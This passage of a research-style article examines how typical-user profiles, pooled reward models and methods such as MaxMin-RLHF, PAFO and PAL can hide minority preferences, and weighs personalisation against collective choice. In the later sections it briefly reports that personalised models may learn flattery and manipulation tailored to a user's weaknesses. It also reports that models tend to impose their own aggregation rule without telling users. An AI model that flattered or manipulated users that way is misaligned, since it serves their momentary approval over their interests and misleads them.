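| is general and vague | 9.6% | 26.8% | 23.1% | 26.1% |
| puts neutrality before information | 10.2% | 40.8% | 46.2% | 58.0% |

Both populations tended to pick answers that GPT-4o-mini judged too long, and a developer who knows this can correct for it before training. But a profile saying that the typical user likes long answers would wrongly predict about 43% of these choices. The typical user also depends on the dataset. In the last row, PRISM participants leaned towards neutral answers, while Arena users leaned away from them.

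Editing the text can also make a preference model more accurate. In two experiments by Wojtowicz and colleagues, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose films. They corrected written statements about what their choices implied, which further improved predictions of their other choices. The participants were reading about themselves, though, so they knew when a statement was wrong.

### Tests against pooled choices

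No published study seems to have counted how many of the people who supplied the data fit a typical-user profile. The closest evidence comes from experiments that predict pooled choices from a constitution, much as researchers predict a single user's choices from that user's profile.

Findeis and colleagues took comparisons from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark in which four people had labelled each pair of answers, and kept only the majority's choice. They wrote constitutions from 65 comparisons and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o matched the labels about as often with a constitution as when simply asked to pick the best answer. They then reversed every label, so that the less popular answer counted as preferred. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one.

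A short written profile can carry a lot of information about preferences that a language model wouldn't predict without it. When a population's preferences are roughly what the model would predict anyway, the profile puts them in readable form but doesn't improve the predictions.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, using six language models on AlpacaEval, Arena and PRISM. With lists of 30 principles, the models correctly predicted about 65% of unseen choices. This average doesn't show which users the lists describe. It would be the same whether a list predicted 65% of every user's choices or 90% for two thirds of users and 15% for the rest.

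### Sixty users who want short answers

Suppose a chatbot has 100 users. Sixty want short answers, and forty want long answers with sources they can check. Each user compares one answer of each kind and picks the kind they want. A language model could summarise their choices in several ways.

| Profile | Users it describes | Correct predictions for the 60 | Correct predictions for the 40 | Correct predictions overall |
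|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The typical user wants short answers." | 60 | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| "The typical user wants medium-length answers with a few sources." | None | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| "Six in ten users want short answers, and four in ten want long ones with sources." | All, as a group | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The majority profile omits the forty who want to check what they read, so a chatbot that followed it would give them unsourced answers.

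The profile of a user who wants medium-length answers does not match any actual user. A medium-length answer might still be a tolerable compromise, like the 300-word answer in the opening example, but a developer could not tell from the profile that users disagree.

The profile with both shares is the most informative, but it doesn't make predictions more accurate. The best guess for an unidentified user is the short answer, whether or not the profile mentions the forty in the minority. A developer who chooses between profiles by the share of correct predictions therefore has no reason to prefer the one that mentions them.

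A test that scores probabilities would distinguish them. Say a language model gives the short answer a 90% chance after reading the majority profile, and a 60% chance after reading the profile with both shares. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to users' actual choices is then

majority profile: 0.9^0.6 × 0.1^0.4 ≈ 0.37

profile with both shares: 0.6^0.6 × 0.4^0.4 ≈ 0.51

Giving every answer a 50% chance would score 0.50, so a model that followed the majority profile literally would do worse than one with no profile.

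### Ten traits at once

Most profiles cover more than length. Suppose a profile lists ten traits, users split 60 to 40 on each, and a user's preference on one gives no clue to the others. The share of users who hold the majority preference on every trait is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

or 0.6%, for the same reason that Daniels found no average airman. Every other combination of preferences is even rarer, so the majority profile is still the best single guess. The average user matches six of its ten lines. About 17% match eight or more, while 37% match five or fewer.

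If instead the same 60% of users hold the majority preference on every trait, the profile fits them perfectly but gets every trait wrong for the other 40%. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a user who is in the minority on formality, detail and communication style, and so gets a chatbot that is unsuitable in all three ways. If each of these traits splits 60/40, 6.4% of users would be in this position when the traits are independent, and 40% when they are perfectly correlated.

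### How pooling hides a minority

A minority preference can disappear before a language model writes anything. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a pooled reward model is always further from the minority's preferences than from the majority's, and that its distance from the minority's preferences increases as the majority grows. In the example, the pooled prediction is 60 percentage points off for each of the forty. If the minority were only 10% of users, the prediction would be 90 points off for them.

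The pooled data show that users disagree about length, but they may not show whether the people who want long answers also want, say, a formal tone. Suppose 60% of users hold the majority preference on each of ten traits, and each comparison varies only one trait. The pooled win rates are the same whether the traits are independent or perfectly correlated. A profile of the majority preferences would fit 0.6% of users in the first case and 60% in the second, and a writer with only the pooled data couldn't tell which case applies.

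Keeping only the majority's label for each comparison, as Findeis and colleagues did with AlpacaEval, can hide disagreement. Suppose 40% of users prefer the long answer in each pair. If a developer asks four randomly chosen users about each pair and settles ties by a coin toss, the long answer gets about 35% of the final labels. With 101 users per pair, it gets only about 2%, so asking more people makes the minority harder to see.

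### What the writer leaves out

Even with complete data, the writer of a short profile has to leave things out. In 100 comparisons by the users in the example, the rule "select the shorter answer" is right 60 times and wrong 40 times, a net score of +20. "Select the longer answer with sources" scores −20, so Findeis and colleagues' method filters it out of the constitution, even if the language model proposed it 40 times. The method also filters out the minority's preference on any other question that divides users.

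The 10% threshold removes preferences that rarely affect a choice, even when nobody disagrees with them. Blind users might all want a chatbot to describe tables in words, but few comparisons would involve both a table and a blind user. Findeis and colleagues use the threshold to avoid rules that are too specific to generalise. This is sensible for predicting most choices, but less sensible for a text that designers will use as a description of everyone.

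Averaging people's preferences before writing the profile can also make disagreement look like indifference. If half of a group loves floral wines and the other half dislikes them equally strongly, their average weight on that trait is zero. On the scale that Wojtowicz and colleagues use, the group would be described as "indifferent" to floral wines, even though every member has a strong preference.

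A language model that writes a profile without explicit rules still selects what to mention, and its selection is harder to inspect. Clifford and colleagues found that different language models wrote noticeably different constitutions from the same data, and that constitutions with different content could predict choices equally well. Whether a profile mentions a preference may therefore depend on which model wrote the profile.

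### What the language model fills in

Language models also add assumptions that don't come from the data. For each trait, Wojtowicz and colleagues' program describes a "typical" person at each end of the scale. A typical lover of floral wines, for example, "enjoys aromatic whites or rosés". The program writes these descriptions from the options alone, before anybody has chosen a wine, so they are guesses about drinkers, though possibly good ones.

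A model that reads a profile can also fill gaps in it. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo the constitutions that GPT-4o had written for the reversed labels, GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance, apparently because it couldn't override its usual preferences. Clifford and colleagues found that two models applying the same principle agreed on which answer it favoured only about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model applied it twice. They warn that a language model may resolve conflicts between principles using its own background preferences, so some of a constitution's apparent accuracy comes from the model reading it.

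A few real choices can sometimes correct a preference model's default assumptions. In a test in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), a model's defaults contradicted two of the user profiles, and summaries based on only two to four choices were enough to fix this. A typical-user profile is based on more choices, but the defaults still matter where those choices conflict or don't cover a question.

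#### A pull towards popular options

Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025), in *The Basic B**** Effect*, studied what language models choose on people's behalf. Their first study used over 110,000 choices by 1,000 American Facebook users about which pages to follow. For each user, GPT-4o chose between two pages the user already followed, up to 50 times. A generic version received no information about the user, while a personalised version received the user's age and gender, ten other pages they followed, and a 20-line summary of their posts.

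Since the user had followed both pages, neither choice could be wrong, and any pattern came from the model. Both versions differed only slightly from picking at random. The generic version chose more popular pages, which lowered the distinctiveness of users' selections by 0.21 standard deviations. The personalised version lowered it by only 0.08, but reduced the range of topics more than the generic version did.

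They found a much larger difference when 348 people each chose at least ten films, ten books and ten podcasts from lists of 150. The generic agent, now using GPT-5-mini, made selections 2.2 standard deviations less distinctive than people's own. The personalised agent's selections were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than people's own, but the items it chose for each person were more alike on one of the two measures of variety. Its summaries also did little to preserve who had unusual tastes, since people with more distinctive selections generally didn't get more distinctive ones from the agent.

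Choosing popular items for a stranger is reasonable because they have the best chance of pleasing any one person. But a developer who treats these choices as describing a population will be misled. If 60% of listeners prefer pop and 40% prefer jazz, the best guess for each unknown listener is pop, so a hundred best guesses will include no jazz.

#### Different models, different typical people

Asking for a whole distribution of preferences might avoid this problem. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) tried this with nine language models whose weights anyone can download. In the main test, they described a traveller and asked a model how likely that person was to fly to each of 300 American airports, repeating each request up to 20 times.

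The most likely destinations soon settled, while the less likely ones kept changing. For travellers from Indianapolis, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave some probability to only 32 of the 300 airports across all 20 answers, compared with 100 for a much smaller Llama model.

The top destination also varied between models. The 70-billion and 405-billion versions of Llama had the same one for only 30% of the 20 traveller descriptions, and the 70-billion and 8-billion versions for 5%. Replacing the 8-billion model with either larger one changed the results more than changing the traveller's age or education did, but switching between the two larger models had about as much effect as the most influential prompt changes.

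Huang and colleagues didn't compare the models' answers with real travellers' choices, so the study can't show which model was most accurate. It does show that asking one model the same question repeatedly is a poor check of accuracy. If a developer asks a model to describe the typical user ten times and gets the same description each time, the model is consistent, but a different model might consistently describe someone else.

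#### The neutrality gap

A careful writer might state that users have no common preference on some point. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found that language models often don't act on such statements. In one test, a prompt describes a user who either likes or avoids risk, and the model predicts whether the user would choose a vivid tangerine phone case or a muted pewter one. When the prompt contains no information about colour preferences, the model's answer tends to change with the user's attitude to risk.

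The researchers then added a sentence stating that the user had no consistent preference about colour. The model could still favour one case, but its answer shouldn't have depended on the user's attitude to risk. They tested five open-weight models this way in 477 invented situations. Changing the unrelated trait still shifted the probability of a choice by more than 15 percentage points in 37.7% to 76.3% of situations, depending on the model. When the added sentence gave a definite preference instead, this happened in at most 3.6% of situations. Ren and colleagues call the difference the "neutrality gap".

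The models often reported the neutral preference correctly when asked, so checking that a model has understood a profile isn't enough. Ren and colleagues reduced the unwanted influence by blocking the model's access to the description of the user's attitude to risk while it compared the options. But the more they blocked this access, the less the model used the description in decisions where risk mattered.

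A typical-user profile might accurately state that users are busy professionals with no common preference about length. A model reading it could still infer from "busy" that they want short answers, and so give short answers to the four in ten who want long ones. Ren and colleagues tested descriptions of invented individuals, not populations. They also didn't test a sentence that gives the split, such as "four in ten want long answers", so it isn't clear whether this would work better.

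#### Flattened groups

Naming the groups in a population doesn't guarantee an accurate picture of them either. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people across 16 American identity groups. The researchers asked each model to answer open questions as a member of a group, and collected 100 answers to each.

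The models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every group and on nearly every measure. When converted to a five-point scale, the answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 usually covered only about three points. Raising GPT-4's temperature, which makes its output more random, produced nonsense before its answers varied in meaning as much as people's did.

Some answers also resembled other people's imitations of a group more than the group's own answers. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as someone with impaired vision, it began by mentioning that it couldn't fully see images of crowds at the border. A profile of "the typical visually impaired user" could contain the same kind of error, linking the disability to opinions that have nothing to do with it.

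Wang and colleagues attribute the lack of variety to training that rewards the most likely text, and expect newer models trained the same way to share the problem. This explanation is incomplete, because a model trained to predict text scores best when its probabilities match how often people write each thing, including rare things. Later training to produce answers that raters approve of may narrow the range further. The four models date from 2023, so the effect may be larger or smaller today.

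### Checking a profile

The most direct check of the profile is to count how many people match every line and how many match most lines. This requires a record of who made each choice. *PAFO* (2026) uses a related measure, the support rate, which is how often other users agree with one person's choices. If ten independent traits each split users 60/40, a "typical" user with all ten majority preferences would have a support rate of 60%, only slightly above the average user's 52%.

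Reports should break accuracy down by group and give the lowest figure along with the average. In the example with groups of sixty and forty, an overall accuracy of 60% would become 100% for the larger group and 0% for the smaller. Findeis and colleagues wrote separate constitutions for two groups of PRISM participants from different regions. One group's constitutions favoured concise answers, and the other's often favoured more detail. Each group's constitutions predicted that group's choices well but not the other group's. The comparison used only 30 choices from one group and 80 from the other, and the researchers tested the constitutions on the same choices they had used to write them.

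The groups that matter may not match demographic categories, so it also helps to calculate accuracy for each person. Dong, Hu and colleagues classify someone as a minority user if the majority's choice matches theirs less than half the time. This requires many choices per person. With only ten, a user who agrees with the majority 60% of the time in the long run has about a one in six chance of being misclassified as a minority user.

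A profile should report how much users vary as well as what is typical. "Prefers short answers (60%)" is barely longer than "prefers short answers", and a designer can see from it that a length setting might be worth adding. For a numerical preference, the profile can give a range, such as the lengths that the middle 80% of users want. It should also mention which preferences tend to go together, because separate percentages for ten traits don't show whether the same people are in the minority each time.

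Finally, a developer can ask the same language model to write a profile from a description of the product alone. If this profile predicts users' choices as well as the original, the data added little to the predictions, as happened with the majority labels in AlpacaEval. Models differ in their assumptions, so the comparison is worth repeating with a second one. Reversing the labels, as Findeis and colleagues did, can help check individual lines of the profile. If the model writes that users value politeness both before and after the reversal, that line didn't come from their choices.

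## Separate models or profiles for separate groups

A developer who finds that one profile fits few users can divide the users into groups and fit a reward model or write a profile for each group. Somebody then has to decide who belongs to which group. If everyone still shares one chatbot, the developer also needs a way to combine the groups' preferences.

### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, fit a separate reward model to each group's choices, then train a single chatbot for whichever group is worst off. If nobody has recorded the groups, a program starts from a guess, works out which model best predicts each annotator's choices, refits the models and repeats. The chatbot's goal in training is to maximise

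lowest average score in any group − β × drift from the starting model

To do this, the program repeatedly finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

In a small test, the language model GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two constructed groups. The majority wanted positive reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short reviews and didn't care about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews and ignored length, so the minority lost out even though short positive reviews would have satisfied both groups.

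Real groups often want incompatible things. Chakraborty and colleagues prove that when groups share one ordinary reward model, a group's loss has a minimum proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the population and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. With two groups, ε is the same for both, so the minimum is four times as large for a 20% minority as for the other 80%. They call this an impossibility result, but they measure each group's loss against a chatbot trained for that group alone. If two groups have different ideal chatbots, any shared chatbot therefore falls short for at least one of them. This is also true of a chatbot trained by MaxMin, which can only change how the loss is divided between the groups.

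Finding the worst-off group also requires comparing one group's scores with another's, and Shirali and colleagues proved that choices don't contain enough information for this. In the admissions example, suppose the chatbot includes the grant information in a share q of its answers, with no limit on drift. Each richer student then gets 1 − q points on average, and each poorer student gets 10q. The worse-off group's average is highest when the two averages are equal, at q = 1/11. Other ways of setting the scores give very different results.

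| How the developer sets the scores | Richer students: without, with grant information | Poorer students: without, with grant information | Answers that include it under MaxMin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 1, 0 | 0, 10 | 9% |
| Each group's scores run from 0 to 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 50% |
| Ten points added to the richer students' scores | 11, 10 | 0, 10 | 100% |

The students always pick the better answer, so all three rows fit their choices equally well. With the original utilities, the method does little for the minority it is meant to protect, because each mention of the grant is worth so much to the poorer students that they soon stop being the worst-off group.

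### Groups with little data

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review test with minorities of different sizes. MaxMin served smaller minorities worse, and a minority had to make up about 20% of the population before its scores came close to the majority's.

According to SharedRep-RLHF, a small group may supply too little data to fit its own reward model accurately. The bound on a reward model's error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of comparisons. If a 1% minority supplies 100 of 10,000 comparisons, the bound for its own model is about ten times as large as for a model that learns from all 10,000. The method therefore learns a set of traits from everybody's comparisons and fits only the weights on those traits separately for each group. It then trains the chatbot for the worst-off group, as MaxMin does.

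They compared the methods on three tasks: film reviews, school mathematics problems and conversations with a single reply. For the first two, they used formulas to simulate both groups' preferences. For film reviews, the majority wanted short text, and the minority cared mostly about a positive tone but also about length. For mathematics, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short solutions and the minority wanted detailed, step-by-step ones. The table gives the minority's average score on these two tasks, where higher is better.

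| Minority's share | Reviews: MaxMin | Reviews: SharedRep | Mathematics: MaxMin | Mathematics: SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | | | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| MaxMin with the true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

Sharing traits helped the smallest minorities on both tasks. In mathematics, however, MaxMin did better once the minority reached 15%, perhaps because the minority then had enough data for its own model and sharing traits hindered it. MaxMin's mathematics scores don't rise steadily with the minority's share, so the 20% threshold found in one film-review experiment may not apply elsewhere.

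Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, avoid sorting people into separate groups. They describe each person as a blend of a few prototypes, which are imaginary users that a program learns from everyone's choices. In one version, each person has an ideal answer, and other answers score lower the further they are from it:

person's ideal = w₁ × prototype 1 + … + w_K × prototype K

No weight can be negative, and the weights add up to 1. If one prototype represents a preference for 100 words and another a preference for 600, the model estimates that a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 prefers 200 words. No blend of these two prototypes can describe someone who wants 1,000 words, so the model understates tastes that are more extreme than any prototype's. As with LoRe, the developer fits only the weights for a new user. If that user hasn't chosen anything yet, Chen and colleagues suggest using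 the average of the existing users, which again treats the person as a typical user.

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on summaries of Reddit posts, with simulated preferences that depended only on length. The majority wanted long summaries and the minority wanted short ones. Given ten choices from each new user, PAL correctly predicted 91.6% of their other choices, compared with 55.3% for an earlier personalized method. This was an easy test because each new user had one of only two opposite tastes. Chen and colleagues also tested PAL on real people's choices between computer-generated pictures, where it was about 2 to 2.5% more accurate than the best earlier model, which had far more parameters. That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the prototypes.

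### Minorities defined by their choices

Groups based on age or nationality can miss people whose tastes are rare within every group. *PAFO* instead identifies minority users by their support rate, the share of other users who agree with their choices. In one of its tests, the minority is the 15% of users with the lowest support rates.

Nobody has to name the groups in advance, but the cut-off can divide people with the same tastes. If sixty users want short answers and forty want long ones, each of the forty agrees with 39 of the other 99 users, a support rate of about 39%. The lowest 15% would be an arbitrary fifteen of the forty. In another population, the fifteen users with the lowest rates might have nothing in common except being unusual. The cut-off would also produce a minority among users who agreed about almost everything.

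The method starts with a reward model trained on everybody and treats it as the majority's specialist. The researchers train a copy further on the minority's choices to get a minority specialist. They then train a single model to reproduce users' actual choices and the score gaps of the specialist for each user's group. The finished model receives a user's identity and some of their past choices, but nobody needs to know their group.

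The researchers tested PAFO on two simulated populations. Personal-LLM had 100 users, each simulated with a blend of existing reward models. DSP had 500 users split among five style preferences, three of which were each held by only 5% of users. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly.

| Method | Personal-LLM: minority | Personal-LLM: majority | DSP: minority | DSP: majority |
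|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Personal model that PAFO builds on | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Extra weight on minority choices | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The pooled model was less accurate than chance for DSP's minority users. PAFO raised their accuracy by 43 percentage points without noticeably hurting the majority, though most of this gain came from the personal model it builds on. PAFO did only slightly better than giving the minority's choices extra weight. On Personal-LLM, the minority had fifteen users with twenty test choices each, so the difference between 73.3% and 75.0% is five choices out of 300.

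The minority specialist still predicted minority users' choices best. A developer who could reliably recognise these users would serve them better with a separate model, but giving that model to majority users by mistake would serve them badly. The researchers haven't yet tested whether real users notice PAFO's gains.

### Several imagined people instead of one

A developer can also keep the idea of a profile but write several. Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025), in *Prompts to Proxies*, do this to reproduce how a population answers a survey. Suppose 60% of people answer yes to a question and 40% answer no. A simulated person who always answers yes gives a total of 100%, and one who always answers no gives 0%, so neither matches the population. Together they match it exactly if the first has a weight of 0.6 and the second 0.4. The same idea applies to a whole survey:

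population's answers = w₁ × answers of person 1 + … + w_J × answers of person J

A single representative is a group with J = 1, so a group can match any population that a single representative can, and many that no single representative can. One simulated person who answered at random with the right odds could also match each total, but would have no settled opinions.

For each survey, a language model wrote up to 300 profiles from lists of attributes such as political ideology and cognitive biases. The program had the model write more of the kinds of profile that gave varied answers to questions on which the others agreed. The researchers then used regression to fit weights for the profiles to real people's answers on 85% of the questions, and tested the weights on the other 15%.

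Across 14 Pew surveys of Americans, the average squared error was 0.014, or about 12 percentage points from an answer's true share. The error was about 16 points when a model was simply asked for diverse people and about 17 with profiles based on US census data. The weights matter at least as much as the profiles. In one survey about science, weighting everyone equally instead of using the regression raised the error from about 9 points to 18, so a varied set of simulated people is not a fair sample unless the weights are based on real answers.

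The simulated people also don't have to resemble the population to predict its answers. Wang, Khoo and Wang reweighted profiles written for the United States to match some of Hong Kong's answers. On average, the reweighted profiles predicted Hong Kong's other answers better than profiles written for Hong Kong did. The Hong Kong profiles did better more often on questions where the two places differed most.

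Like pooled win rates, survey totals don't show which preferences are held by the same people, so very different groups of simulated people can match the totals equally well. A developer can use the weighted group to estimate totals, but not to identify which real people are in the minority on several questions at once.

Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, offer a way to choose profiles so that each represents an equal share of real people. They ask people for their opinions in free text, then use a language model to write a short list of statements that represents them and to predict how much each person would like each statement. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. They look for a statement that some group of 20 would rate highly, assign it to the 20 who like it most, and repeat this with those who remain.

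If the model does both jobs perfectly, no group of 20 can find another statement that every member approves of more than any member approves of their own. The method would typically give three statements to the sixty users who want short answers and two to the forty who want long ones with sources. As with the proportional rules tested on the Moral Machine data, nobody has to list the groups first. But a small group with an important need can still go unmentioned. With five statements, a group must make up 20% of the population to be sure of getting one, and guaranteeing one to a group of 2% would require fifty statements.

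### Personal preferences or collective decisions

Several profiles can show a developer that users disagree, but they don't settle whether the chatbot should treat those users differently. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper from June 2026, argues that it usually should. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should draw on the theory of voting and collective decisions when people's feedback conflicts.

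The case for using personal preferences is strongest when a decision affects only one user. If a hundred users disagree about how long a chatbot's answers should be, a shared chatbot that follows a majority vote might satisfy sixty of them, while one that knows each user's taste can satisfy them all. The position paper calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that some people gain and nobody loses.

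But some decisions have to be the same for everyone, so the position paper proposes "bounded personalization". Chatbots could freely adapt their style, level of detail and language to each user. They could adapt on value-laden or sensitive topics only with safeguards, and never on factual accuracy or content that harms other people. The test is whether a behaviour mainly affects the user or also affects others.

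People can apply this test and still disagree about where the boundaries lie. A user who asks for news from only one political side seems to be making a private choice, but the position paper warns that many such choices could erode the shared knowledge that public debate needs. It suggests that "transparent deliberation and contestable processes" could make the boundaries legitimate, which means deciding them collectively. The case for explicit social choice is strongest here, because no user can settle such a boundary alone.

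Personal models also seem to avoid the problem of drawing groups, since everyone is their own group, whereas methods that use groups depend heavily on how somebody draws them. If a developer divided the students in the admissions example by region, and each region had the same mix of 80% richer and 20% poorer students, every regional reward model would give the higher score to leaving out the grant information. MaxMin would then leave it out too, even though the developer fitted separate models to protect minorities. Proportional voting rules can protect groups that nobody has listed, but somebody still has to decide who gets a vote.

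Having little data is a more serious problem for personal models. The position paper argues that developers can learn a user's tastes from a few examples, and it reports gains of 15 to 30% from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised writing and other tasks. It adds that a single processor can serve thousands of small add-ons to one language model, so the cost may not be prohibitive. However, when Eldagla and colleagues tested their Reward Basis Decomposition on real people's choices between chatbot answers, the personal terms added almost nothing. Collective decisions don't always need as much data, because people can vote on a written rule. For example, a few blind users can ask for tables to be put into words without first making hundreds of comparisons, though they still need other people's support or a rule that protects small groups.

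A personal model may also learn to satisfy wishes that harm the user. In *PRISM-X*, people gave higher ratings to more flattering conversations. The position paper lists further dangers, including manipulation tailored to a person's weaknesses and chatbots that keep people comfortable with views they might otherwise have revised. It responds that shared models also influence people, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. This is a good reason to worry about shared models, but it doesn't make personal ones safer. The proposed safeguards, such as letting users inspect and delete what a system has learned about them, would help people who notice a problem more than those who enjoy being flattered.

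Voting doesn't remove this danger either, because a majority can want something harmful. Both approaches need limits that neither a user's preferences nor a vote can easily override.

### Who chooses the rule

Even people who agree to make a decision together may disagree about how to combine their preferences. Suppose two friends ask a chatbot to choose between two restaurants, C and D. One friend rates C at 1 and D at 4, and the other rates C at 9 and D at 4. C has the higher total, 10 against 8, but D has the higher minimum, 4 against 1. Choosing the higher total is the same as choosing the higher average utility, while choosing the higher minimum follows the same principle as MaxMin.

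Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, tested whether language models ask users which rule they want. The August 2026 audit gave three models two users' ratings of five options. Half of the cases used invented ratings and half used real film ratings from the website MovieLens. In 1,200 cases, the two rules favoured different options. The request either didn't mention the rule, told the model to consult the user if reasonable approaches led to different choices, or let the model choose an approach.

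| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended an option when the request didn't mention the rule | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
| Recommended an option when told to consult the user | 0.08% | 0% | 0% |
| Recommended an option when allowed to choose the approach | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Chose the highest total when allowed to choose: invented ratings | 79.2% | 52.8% | 81.0% |
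| Chose the highest total when allowed to choose: film ratings | 58.3% | 40.5% | 86.0% |

The models almost always chose an option themselves unless the user told them not to. It is natural to give a recommendation when asked for one, but the users may not realise that another reasonable rule would have favoured a different option. When told to consult, the models nearly always explained which approach led to which option and asked the user to decide. This shows that they can follow the instruction, but not that they would notice the need to consult without it. They still made a recommendation in at least 82.8% of the cases where both users had the same favourite, so they weren't simply refusing to recommend anything.

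A user who lets the model decide also can't predict which rule its choice will match. The three models differed from one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol chose the option with the highest total much less often with film ratings than with invented ratings. In a smaller test, repeating a request changed the chosen option in 8% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 10% for Qwen and 20% for Claude.

Du's cases were simpler than most real decisions, with only two people and numerical ratings on a shared scale. Larger groups that express their wishes in words might get different responses. The models were inconsistent even though they could apply the rules. When Du named the rule, all three models picked the correct option in all 1,500 tests, so users who know which rule they want can ask for it.
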